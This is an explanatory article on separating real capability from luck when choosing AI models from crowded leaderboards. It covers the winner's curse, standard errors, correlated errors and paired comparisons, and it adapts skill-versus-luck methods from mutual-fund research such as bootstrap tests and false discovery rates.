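# Telling capability from luck when choosing AI models from crowded leaderboards

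## Why the highest score on a leaderboard is usually too high

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, each with a way of marking the answer. A model's score is usually its average over all the tasks, which for pass/fail marking is the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard ranks models by score. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-engineering problems from 12 code repositories, and its leaderboard had 173 entries in the early-2026 snapshot studied in *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026). Companies use leaderboards to choose models, and researchers cite first place when they claim the state of the art (SOTA).

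Those 500 problems stand in for a much larger supply of similar ones, and a buyer wants to know how often a model would solve problems of that kind. That rate is the model's true score, the average it would get over unlimited tasks of the same kind. For ranking, a model's capability on a benchmark is its true score. The observed score is only an estimate, and *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, criticizes the field for mostly treating that estimate as the true score.

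Luck is the part of the gap between a model's observed and true scores that comes from chance. It has two sources, which Wang separated in 2025, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The first is the choice of tasks, since a different 500 tasks might have suited the model better or worse. The second is variation in the model's own answers. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *evalci* notes that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two different models.

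The standard error measures how far luck typically moves a score from its true value. For pass/fail tasks it is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true score and N is the number of tasks. For a model with a true score of 75%, tested on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/500) = 0.0194, or 1.94 percentage points. The model's observed score will fall within 1.94 points of 75% about two times in three, and within 3.88 points about 19 times in 20. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to print the standard error beside every score.

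### Unbiased scores, biased winner

If a model with a true score of 75% took many different 500-task benchmarks, its good and bad luck would cancel out and its scores would average 75%. Statisticians would therefore call each score an unbiased estimate. But anyone who takes the top score on a leaderboard has picked it because it was high, and a score can be high because the model is good or because it was lucky, so this choice favors lucky models as well as capable ones.

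A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, makes this exact. Call the model at the top of the board L and the model with the highest true score B. They may or may not be the same model. Then:

observed(L) − true(L) ≥ observed(L) − true(B) ≥ observed(B) − true(B)

The left-hand inequality holds because no model has a higher true score than B, and the right-hand one holds because no model has a higher observed score than L. B is the best model whatever the benchmark shows, so its luck averages zero. The leader's luck is never smaller than B's, so its average is at least zero, and it is above zero whenever another model can overtake B by chance. This holds even if luck is not normally distributed or is correlated across models.

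This is the winner's curse, a term from the oil industry. Three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971, after years of competitive bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. As Thaler and Imas (2025) recount in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, the engineers noticed that the tracts their company won usually held less oil than expected. A company won mainly where its geologists had been too hopeful, so estimates that were right on average were still too high for the tracts it won. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguished two versions: the winner may pay more than the tract is worth, or the tract may be worth less than the winner estimated. Only the second, milder version applies to leaderboards, because nobody bids on them. The engineers also saw that the number of rivals matters, writing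 that a company may feel fine after beating two or three others but should feel "Ill" after beating 50.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extended the point from auctions to decisions in general. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Researchers who rank investment funds by past returns have the same problem.

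### Twenty equal models

Suppose 20 models take the same 500 tasks and all have a true score of exactly 75%. Each measured score has a standard error of 1.94 points, so any given model has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 78.9%, two standard errors above its true score. If the models' errors were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 would score that high.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, averages 1.87. The top scorer among 20 equally capable models should therefore score 1.87 × 1.94 = 3.6 points too high on average, so the leaderboard will typically show a 75% model at about 78.6%. The lowest score will typically be too low by about the same amount, so luck alone would produce a gap of about seven points between first and last place.

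Independence is too strong an assumption here because the models were tested on the same tasks. If the benchmark has an unusual number of easy problems, every model's score rises. The error correlation, ρ, measures how closely two models' luck moves together. In Smith and Winkler's smallest example, reprinted in Ben-Haim's notes, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the two errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the larger of the two overstates the truth on average. If the errors always coincide, the two estimates are always equal, so picking the larger one adds no bias.

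The same reasoning works for any number of models. Split each model's luck into a shared part and a part of its own:

luck of model k = standard error × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Uₖ)

C is one standard normal draw common to all the models, and each Uₖ is a separate draw for model k. The weights keep every model's standard error unchanged and make the correlation between any two models equal to ρ. The shared part moves all the models by the same amount, so it cannot affect who comes first, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts compete, which gives:

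expected excess = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × expected maximum of K standard normal draws

With ρ = 0.7 and K = 20, the excess is 1.94 × 0.548 × 1.87, or about 2.0 points instead of 3.6. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a model with the same split between shared and individual error, and its equation reduces to this one when all the candidates have the same true score. The formula assumes that all the models have the same true score and standard error, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the errors are roughly normal. The normality assumption is safe with 500 tasks and a score of 75%, but less so with 50 tasks or a score near 100%.

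The value of 0.7 is only an illustration. A reader needs the actual correlations to do this calculation for a real leaderboard, and Miller recommended that developers publish them when they compare several models. Shared luck still affects the scores. It may shift the whole table two points up or down, but it has no upward bias.

### What makes the excess grow or shrink

K in the formula is the number of tries. A try is any model, variant, training run, prompt or setting that somebody scored and could have reported as the winner, even if it has no row in the table. For equal models with a true score of 75% on 500 tasks, the excess grows with K as follows.

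| Tries (K) | Expected maximum of K draws | Excess if luck is independent (points) | Excess if ρ = 0.7 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

The first few tries inflate the top score most. With ρ = 0.7, going from one try to five adds 1.2 points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.7. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that for well-behaved errors the excess grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of K. A common shortcut approximates the expected maximum as √(2 ln K), but Hu and Tang point out that this works only for large K. For four tries, the shortcut gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03.

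Adding tasks reduces the excess slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the excess takes four times as many. In the twenty-model example with ρ = 0.7, the excess would fall to 1.0 point with 2,000 tasks and rise above 6 points with only 50. Xu and colleagues estimate an excess of about 0.1 to 3.9 points on real leaderboards, and give the same fourfold rule, provided that the models and the kind of task stay the same. Running each model several times on the same tasks and averaging the results is often cheaper than writing new tasks, but it reduces only the noise in the answers, not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark.

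The size of the overestimate also depends on how much the models truly differ. It is largest when they are equal, because only luck can then separate them. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and independent errors. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced their original figures, which were too low because of a fault in the simulation. The corrected figures show that the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three.

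Hu and Tang's equation does the same for a larger field whose true scores follow a bell curve. Write s for the standard deviation of the true scores and e for the individual part of the standard error, which is 1.94 × √(1 − 0.7) = 1.06 points in the running example. Then:

expected excess = expected maximum of K draws × e²/√(s² + e²)

For 20 models, the excess falls from 2.0 points when s is zero to 1.4 when s is one point, 0.9 when s is two and 0.5 when s is four, because a high score reflects capability more when the models truly differ more.

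When one model is far ahead, luck hardly affects the ranking. Suppose that 19 models have a true score of 75% and one has 85%. On 500 tasks, luck typically moves the difference between two such models by about 1.5 points, so the best model practically always comes first, whichever tasks are drawn. Its score is therefore not selected for luck and averages 85%, with the ordinary standard error of 1.6 points. Language model leaderboards seldom have such a clear leader. Xu and colleagues observe that the number of competing models has grown rapidly while the gaps between the best of them have narrowed, and both changes make the winner's curse worse.

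### Three questions about first place

People tend to use a top score to answer three questions at once: whether the leader is really the best model, what its true score is, and how many models on the board beat a baseline, a fixed model used for comparison.

In the example of the twenty equal models, a buyer who picks the leader loses nothing, because no model is better than the others. But a buyer who plans around the leader's score of 77% will get 75%, and may well conclude that the model has got worse since its release. If the baseline is also known to have a true score of 75%, about ten of the twenty models will appear to beat it, even though they are all equally good.

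Even a correct choice can come with an inflated score. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, options two standard errors apart lead to the right choice 92% of the time, but the winner's estimate is still somewhat too high on average. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same tasks cancels the luck they share, which helps show which model is better and which models beat the baseline, but all of that luck remains in the leader's own score.

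### Luck, leakage and tuning to the test

Besides luck, leakage can make a score too high. Leakage, also called contamination, means that the benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model can recall what it was supposed to work out. This raises the model's score whether or not anyone ranks it against others, and averaging over repeated runs does not remove the effect. A larger benchmark does not help if the extra tasks have leaked too.

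Tuning to the test means repeatedly using the benchmark's own tasks to decide which changes to a model or its prompt to keep. It can be deliberate gaming or ordinary development work. Luck plays a part in tuning, since a change is often kept partly because it happens to suit those particular tasks. But tuning repeats the selection, and each round builds on the winner of the last. Hu and Tang let models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored better on one small, reused set of tasks. The amount by which scores on those tasks exceeded accuracy on held-out tasks grew during the first rounds, and they caution that formulas for a single selection on fresh tasks do not describe this repeated process.

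Keeping a benchmark secret prevents most leakage and makes tuning harder, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck. Xu and colleagues point out that luck still inflates the top score when nothing has leaked, the list of models is fixed and each model takes the hidden tasks only once. Because of luck, the leader's score can drop on fresh tasks even if there was no cheating. In the twenty-model example with ρ = 0.7, the expected drop without cheating is about two points, so a drop of ten would need another explanation.

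## How fund researchers separate skill from luck

A mutual fund pools its investors' money and usually spends it on shares. The manager of an active fund picks shares in the hope of beating the market, while an index fund holds the market and charges less. Investors who pick an active fund by its past returns face the winner's curse in a large field. By January 2005 the United States had over 4,500 mutual funds that invested in shares. Finance researchers have tried since the 1960s to tell skilled managers from lucky ones. They use different methods to test whether any fund has skill, to estimate how many funds have it, and to test whether it lasts.

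### Alpha and its t-statistic

A high return may only mean that a fund took more risk in a good decade. To allow for this, researchers compare each fund with a passive portfolio that had the same exposure to known market risks. They construct the comparison with a regression on the fund's monthly returns:

fund return − Treasury bill rate = α + b × market + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + residual

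"Market" is the return on the whole stock market minus that on Treasury bills. "Size" is the return on small companies minus that on large ones, "value" is the return on companies that are cheap relative to their book value minus that on expensive ones, and "momentum" is the return on recent winners minus that on recent losers. An investor could earn any of these four returns by following a fixed rule. The slopes b, s, h and m measure how strongly the fund moved with each.

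Alpha (α) is the average return that the four leave unexplained. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) interprets it as the fund's return beyond that of a comparable passive portfolio. If that portfolio returned 9% a year on average and the fund returned 10%, the fund's alpha was 1% a year. Unless stated otherwise, the alphas below are net of fees and trading costs, so a manager with a true alpha of zero picks shares just well enough to cover the fund's costs.

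An estimated alpha, like an observed score, partly reflects luck. Dividing it by its standard error gives the t-statistic, so a t-statistic of 2 means the estimate is two standard errors above zero. Researchers usually rank funds by t-statistic because short-lived and very risky funds have noisy alphas, which would otherwise fill both ends of the list.

Estimates of a fund's alpha are very noisy. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) puts the standard deviation of a typical US fund's monthly return at about 5%, and the share of variance explained by the regression at about 80%. The standard error of alpha is then √(0.05² × 0.2/T) a month, where T is the number of months, or about 3.5 percentage points a year for a five-year record, 2.0 for 15 years and 1.4 for 32 years. Most investors would be very happy with a true alpha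 of 2% a year, but that is only slightly more than half the standard error after five years.

Suppose that 1,000 funds with five-year records all have a true alpha of zero, meaning that their managers have no ability to beat the market after costs. About 25 of them will still have t-statistics above 1.96, a common bar for statistical significance. If their luck is independent and roughly normal, the highest estimated alpha will average 3.24 standard errors above zero, or about 11% a year.

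### Does any fund have skill?

The calculation above assumes that luck follows a bell curve and that all funds are equally noisy. Neither is true of real funds. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, rejected the bell curve for 48% of the funds they tested, and they found that most funds take similar risks while a sizable minority take far more. They therefore used a bootstrap, which estimates how much results vary by chance by repeatedly redrawing the data that researchers already have. It works as follows:

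1. Run the regression for every fund. Save its estimated alpha, its slopes and its monthly residuals, which are the parts of its returns that the regression leaves unexplained.
2. Subtract the estimated alpha from the fund's returns. The fund keeps its risks and its good and bad months, but its true alpha is now exactly zero.
3. Draw months at random from this adjusted record to make a new history. The same month can come up more than once, and some months will not come up at all.
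4. Run the regression again on the new history. Any alpha that appears is luck.
5. Do this for every fund, rank the results, and record the best, the second best and so on.
6. Repeat the whole procedure at least 1,000 times, then compare the real best fund with all the simulated best funds, the real second-best fund with the simulated second-best funds, and so on down the ranking.

For example, a fund's residuals over five months might be +2%, +1%, 0%, −1% and −2%, which average zero. A random redraw might produce +2%, +1%, +1%, 0% and −1%, which average +0.6%. The fund now appears to have an alpha of 0.6% a month, although its true alpha is zero. Thousands of redraws show how good the top fund would look if no fund had skill. If the real top fund does better than 95% of the simulated ones, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The comparison allows for the winner's curse because each simulated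 winner also came first out of a full field of funds.

Kosowski and colleagues applied the method to US funds from 1975 to 2002. Of the 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns, they expected nine to have an estimated alpha above 10% a year by luck alone, but 29 did. They also expected 63 funds below −6% a year and found 128. In the journal version, Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006) concluded that a sizable minority of managers pick shares well enough to more than cover their costs. We cannot tell from the excess of 20 funds above 10% which 20 of the 29 have skill. The second-best fund by estimated alpha did not beat what the bootstrap produced for second place, so even a very high rank can be luck.

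The method belongs to a family of tests. Halbert White, one of the study's authors, had published the Reality Check in 2000. It tests whether the best of many forecasting models or trading rules beats a benchmark by more than the best of an equally large set of useless ones would. Zhao, Sun and Feng (2026), in *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection*, list two successors from 2005. Hansen's is another test of the same kind, and Romano and Wolf's is a stepwise procedure that also identifies individual winners while limiting the chance of even one false pick. The deflated Sharpe ratio has a similar purpose and discounts one strategy's record for the number of strategies tried.

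### Resampling funds separately or together

Fama and French asked the same question about US funds from 1984 to 2006 and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They ran 10,000 simulations with every true alpha set to zero, and found that few active funds earned enough to cover their costs. Even funds with strongly positive alpha estimates over their whole histories probably had negative true ones. They found signs of both good and bad managers only when they added back the costs in expense ratios. True alphas before those expenses seemed to have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, which would put only about 2.3% of funds above 2.5% a year.

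The two studies used similar data but resampled it differently. Kosowski and colleagues resampled each fund separately, so one fund's simulated history might include March 1990 twice while another's left it out. Fama and French resampled whole months, keeping the residuals of all the funds in each month together, as Cochrane explains in his notes on the paper.

This matters because funds often hold the same shares. If a popular company has a good month, hundreds of funds may be lucky at once. Resampling each fund separately removes this correlation, so good and bad luck nearly always balance out across the simulated funds, and the 90th-percentile result hardly changes from one simulation to the next. It varies more in real data, and researchers who ignore this can mistake shared luck for skill. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on British funds and found that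 the Kosowski method gave narrower confidence intervals. Kosowski and colleagues had foreseen the problem and reported that their results held when they allowed for correlated residuals.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) tested both methods on simulated funds whose skill they knew. They started from real funds with complete records, set the alphas to zero or gave a few funds a positive alpha, and resampled the months. They then deleted some observations to imitate the short histories in the real data.

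With no skilled funds in the simulation, a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When Harvey and Liu used data for 1984 to 1988, the Kosowski method did so 8.5% of the time for the best fund and 23.2% of the time for the 90th percentile. They blame this mainly on the method leaving market returns in their original order, or redrawing them separately, instead of drawing them from the same months as the funds' residuals. Variants that kept all the funds together but treated market returns the same way also raised too many false alarms, though usually fewer.

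The Fama–French method had the opposite fault of missing skill that existed. Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds a substantial alpha, equal to 0.75 times the volatility of each fund's residual returns. At the 10% significance level, the method detected skill in at most 15% of the simulations, whichever percentile they used. That is barely better than the 10% that a test with no ability to detect skill could reach through false alarms alone.

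The fault came from funds with short histories. Fama and French included any fund with at least eight months of returns, and 371 of the 4,007 funds in Harvey and Liu's data had no more than 24. When the simulation draws months from the whole period, a fund with 23 months of returns may end up with as few as 11 or as many as 42. With few months, the standard error is estimated poorly and is sometimes far too small, which makes the t-statistic very large. Contrary to what Fama and French had argued, funds with too many months don't offset those with too few, because a t-statistic based on 36 months behaves much like one based on 24, while one based on 12 is extreme much more often. The luck-only simulation therefore produced some funds with such extreme results that real skilled managers looked ordinary by comparison.

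Harvey and Liu propose either requiring a minimum history, such as 60 months, or discarding implausible t-statistics from the simulations. With these changes, the Fama–French method produced false alarms at close to the right rate and detected skill more often. When they applied it to real funds, the evidence for skill fell between that of the two original studies.

### How many funds have skill?

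One skilled manager among thousands would mean that skill exists, but knowing this would not help an investor much. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates how common skill is. It divides funds into three groups, which it calls skilled (positive true alpha), zero-alpha, and unskilled (negative true alpha). These labels refer to results after costs, so an "unskilled" manager may be good at picking shares but charge too much.

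Counting the funds with high t-statistics overstates the number of skilled funds because some zero-alpha funds are lucky. Correcting the count requires an estimate of the null share, π0, which here is the proportion of all funds with a true alpha of zero. Some earlier researchers assumed that every fund had zero alpha (π0 = 1), while others reported the raw count, which amounts to assuming π0 = 0. Barras and colleagues instead estimated π0 from the data, using a method the statistician John Storey published in 2002.

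The method uses each fund's p-value, which is the probability that a fund with a true alpha of zero would have a t-statistic at least as far from zero, in either direction. Among zero-alpha funds, 10% have a p-value below 0.1, another 10% have one between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so their p-values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The p-values of skilled and unskilled funds should pile up near 0. Above some cutoff λ, nearly all the p-values should therefore come from zero-alpha funds:

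share of funds with p above λ ≈ π0 × (1 − λ)

Dividing both sides by 1 − λ gives the estimate:

π0 ≈ (share of funds with p above λ)/(1 − λ)

For example, if 30% of funds have p-values above 0.6, then π0 is about 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The estimate requires two-sided p-values. In a one-sided test for positive alpha, the truly bad funds would have p-values near 1, and the method would count them as zero-alpha funds.

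With π0 in hand, the number of lucky winners follows. In a two-sided test at significance level γ, half of the false alarms are on the positive side, so:

lucky winners = π0 × γ/2

skilled winners = apparent winners − π0 × γ/2

Barras and colleagues illustrate this with an invented population of funds that resembles their real one, in which skilled funds have a true alpha of 3.8% a year and unskilled funds have −3.2%. In a test at the 10% level, a fund counts as a winner if its t-statistic is above 1.65.

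| Group | Share of all funds | Chance of a t-statistic above 1.65 | Apparent winners, as a share of all funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero alpha | 75% | 5% | 3.75% |
| Skilled | 2% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unskilled | 23% | practically 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.6% |

The false discovery rate among the winners is 3.75/5.6, so about two thirds of the funds that look skilled are lucky. The rate is this high, even though the test catches 91% of the skilled funds and wrongly flags only 5% of the zero-alpha ones, because zero-alpha funds far outnumber skilled ones. With a stricter 5% test, about half of the apparent winners would still be false. The same 3.75% of all funds look unskilled through bad luck, but 20.3% of all funds fall below −1.65, so more than four fifths of the apparent losers really are unskilled.

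The real data covered 2,076 US share funds with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2006. Barras and colleagues estimated that 75.4% of them had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled and 0.6% were skilled. In a test at the 20% significance level, 170 funds, or 8.2%, looked like winners, but luck alone would account for 7.6%. The remaining 0.6% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the researchers could not rule out that every apparent winner was lucky. They estimated that skill had been more common earlier, with 14.4% of funds skilled in the data up to the end of 1989.

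### The objection that the method misses real skill

The estimate of π0 relies on skilled and unskilled funds having small p-values. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou object that many don't, because fund returns are so noisy. If a fund has a true alpha of 2% a year and 180 months of data, the average length of the real records, the standard error of its estimated alpha is also about 2% a year, so its t-statistic will average only about 1. Roughly a third of such funds will have p-values above 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method treats that third as zero-alpha funds and doubles their number to account for zero-alpha funds expected below the cutoff. It therefore counts about two thirds of all funds with a true alpha of 2% as having zero alpha.

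Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou confirmed this with simulations. When the simulated records resembled real ones, the method misclassified 90% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 1% a year, 65% of those at 2%, and about 30% of those at 3.5%. Barras and colleagues had checked their method on simulated funds that were easier to classify, because every fund had 384 months of data and all the nonzero alphas were very large.

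Adding funds does not remove the bias. Only longer records help, and when the true alphas are as small as 1% a year, even two hundred years of data may not be enough. In one simulated population, only about 6% of funds had zero alpha and the rest had alphas of plus or minus 1%, but the method estimated the zero-alpha share at 80%. An estimate of 75% could therefore come from a population in which most funds have zero alpha or from one in which hardly any do.

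Fund expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have positive alpha before them. When Barras and colleagues repeated their analysis on returns before expenses, they found positive alpha in only 9.6% of funds. They explained that adding back such a small amount barely changes a t-statistic, which makes skill hard to detect. This explanation is fair, but it also supports the objection that the method can count funds with small positive alphas as having none.

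Luck can also be correlated across funds, which can make estimates of the share of funds with zero alpha less precise. Barras and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.08 between the residuals of two funds and concluded that this was too low to matter. But Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou estimated how funds with similar investment styles move together and included this in their simulations. This correlation did not add to the bias, but it made the range of likely estimates about five to seven times as wide. Even with large true alphas, more than a quarter of the simulated samples gave estimates of the zero-alpha share above 90% when the true share was 75%.

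Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) defended their original method in a reply to critics, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*. They reproduced the critics' results, but showed that reasonable changes to the simulation settings made the bias much smaller. With data extended to 2018, the chance of misclassifying a fund with a true alpha of 2% a year was 32%, not 65%. They agreed that anyone using the method in finance should first examine how the data arise, especially when the sample is small.

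The two sides agree on the direction of the bias but disagree about its size. When tests are weak, the method reports too many zero-alpha funds and too few skilled ones. The 75.4% is better read as the share of funds whose alpha the tests could not distinguish from zero, and the 0.6% is probably too low. This error is safer for investors who mainly want to avoid lucky funds than for those who lose by overlooking a good one. Harvey and Liu (2020) therefore weigh missed discoveries against false ones in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*. The same bias affects estimates of π0 for AI models when their true differences from a baseline are small compared with the noise.

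### Does skill last?

An investor earns only a fund's future returns, so the most useful test is whether past winners keep winning. Researchers traditionally ranked funds by their performance over the previous one to three years, then tracked the later returns of the top tenth. Fama and French argue that rankings over such short periods are mostly noise, so this test may find little persistence even if some managers are skilled. The test also selects the top tenth regardless of how many funds are skilled. If only 2% are, at least four fifths of the top tenth are unskilled.

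Barras and colleagues let the number of funds vary instead. At the end of each year from 1979 to 2005, they calculated every fund's p-value from the previous five years of data. They chose the significance level that brought the estimated false discovery rate among the winners as close as possible to a target, such as 10%. They put equal amounts into all the funds that passed, held this portfolio for a year, and then chose again. Because each choice used only earlier data, a fund's later return did not include the luck that had helped it qualify.

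With a 10% target, the portfolios earned an alpha of 1.45% a year after expenses from 1980 to 2006, with a p-value of 0.04. Alpha fell as the target loosened, to 1.15% with a 30% target, 0.95% with 50%, 0.68% with 70% and 0.39% with 90%. This steady decline is what we would expect if stricter targets let in fewer lucky funds, and it is better evidence than the p-value, which comes from the best of five portfolios.

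For comparison, Barras and colleagues followed portfolios of the top tenth of funds by t-statistic, measured over the previous one or three years. The portfolio with the 10% target did better in most years and was much more selective, holding about 3% of all funds on average. But it often missed its target. In some years there were too few skilled funds to reach a false discovery rate of 10%, and the estimated rate averaged 41.5%. The portfolio's advantage shrank in later years, as skilled funds became rarer.

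Skill did not last long. Only 37% of the funds chosen under the 10% target still qualified a year later, and only 3% after three years. When Barras and colleagues treated each five-year record as a separate fund, they classed 2.4% as skilled, compared with 0.6% over each fund's whole lifetime. One explanation is Berk and Green's (2004) theory that investors pour money into successful funds until the managers run out of good ways to invest it. Consistent with this, 18% of the funds that attracted the most new money were skilled in the five years up to the inflow, but only 2.4% in the five years after.

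### Applying the methods to models

A model's benchmark results are structured much like a fund's monthly returns, so researchers can apply most of these methods to models. Two of the difficulties should be smaller for models. If every model answers every task, none has the kind of short history that spoiled the Fama–French test. Heavy use also does not lower a model's true score, provided that its developer leaves it unchanged. But correlated luck may be a bigger problem for models than for funds, because the models share all their tasks.

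| Fund research | AI leaderboards |
|---|---|
| One month's return | Result on one task |
| Length of the record in months | Number of tasks in the benchmark |
| Market benchmark with the same risks | Baseline model |
| True alpha | Difference between a model's true score and the baseline's |
| t-statistic of alpha | Difference in observed scores divided by its standard error |
| Zero-alpha fund | Model with the same true score as the baseline |
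| Correlation between funds' residuals | Error correlation between models |
| Fund family, a company that runs many funds | Developer that tests many variants |
| Returns after the fund was chosen | Scores on fresh tasks |

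## Measuring the noise in a single comparison

To tell whether one model is better than another, a reader can divide the difference between their scores by its standard error, as with a fund's t-statistic. The standard error should include every source of chance that could have changed the result. The formula √(p(1 − p)/N) includes only the choice of tasks and the sampling of answers, and it is valid only if the tasks are unrelated.

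A larger benchmark averages out noise that affects each task separately, but not noise that affects all the tasks at once. For example, if a prompt happens to suit one model better than the other, adding tasks will not remove the advantage. Only repeating the evaluation with other prompts can show how large it is.

| Source of noise | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Spread of the models' differences from task to task | More tasks |
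| Related tasks | Clustered standard errors | More groups of tasks |
| Sampling of answers | Repeated runs with the same settings | More runs or more tasks |
| Random seed in training | Several trainings that differ only in the seed | More training runs |
| Prompt wording | Several reasonable prompts for both models | More prompts |
| Automated judge | Several judge models and judge instructions | More judges and instructions |
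| Machines and software | The same evaluation on several setups | Identical setups for both models, or more setups |

### Comparing models task by task

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 78% on the same 500 tasks, with one run each. A passes 35 tasks that B fails, and B passes 25 that A fails.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 365 | 35 | 400 |
| A fails | 25 | 75 | 100 |
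| Total | 390 | 110 | 500 |

A reader who has only the two scores must treat their errors as independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500), or 2.58 points, so A's lead is only 0.78 standard errors.

With results for each task, the reader can subtract B's result from A's one task at a time. The difference is +1 on 35 tasks, −1 on 25 and 0 on the other 440. It averages 10/500, or two points, as before. Its variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

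60/500 − 0.02² = 0.1196

The paired standard error is √(0.1196/500), or 1.55 points, so A's lead is 1.29 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for A's true lead runs from −1 to +5 points, so the comparison does not show which model is better. Without pairing, the interval would run from −3 to +7.

Pairing helps because mostly the same tasks are easy or hard for both models. The 440 tasks on which both models gave the same result favor neither, so the evidence comes from the other 60. A fair coin tossed 60 times would split 35 to 25, or more unevenly, about a quarter of the time.

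Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which in 2024 set out paired and clustered standard errors for language model benchmarks, gives a formula for readers who lack task-level results but know the error correlation ρ:

paired SE² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B)

In the example, ρ is 0.64. When the correlation hasn't been published, a rule of thumb from Wang (2025) can be used instead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's own score. Here that would be 1.79 points, fairly close to the correct 1.55. For two models with similar scores, the rule assumes a correlation of 0.5, so it can greatly overestimate the standard error for near-identical models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found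 correlations between 0.45 and 0.99 among neighbors in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

### More tasks or more runs

When each model answers each of N tasks K times, the paired standard error follows from:

SE² = (T + (S(A) + S(B))/K)/N

T is the variance across tasks of the gap between the two models' chances of passing. S(A) and S(B) are the variances of each model's answers to the same task, averaged over all tasks. More tasks reduce both kinds of noise, but more runs reduce only the answer noise. If answer noise accounts for 0.08 of the 0.1196 in the example, five runs of each model would cut the standard error from 1.55 to 1.05 points, but no number of runs could bring it below 0.89.

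Wang found that answer noise usually makes up most of the noise in a paired comparison, so extra runs can help a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing alone or averaging over many runs alone lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

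The standard error must be calculated from each task's average score across runs, because ten answers to each of 500 tasks are not 5,000 independent results. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls treating them as independent "pseudoreplication" and warns that it can make confidence intervals more than ten times too narrow.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured answer noise in coding agents, which work through a task in many steps with software tools. They tested three models, each with two sets of tools and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. One agent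 averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. By the usual formula, a single run of that agent has a total standard error of 1.9 points, so answer noise made up roughly half the variance.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs would give the same numbers without accounting for the choice of tasks. These runs can therefore show which agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not on other tasks of the same kind. Error bars calculated only from repeated runs also ignore the choice of tasks, a mistake Wang found in the paper introducing Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents.

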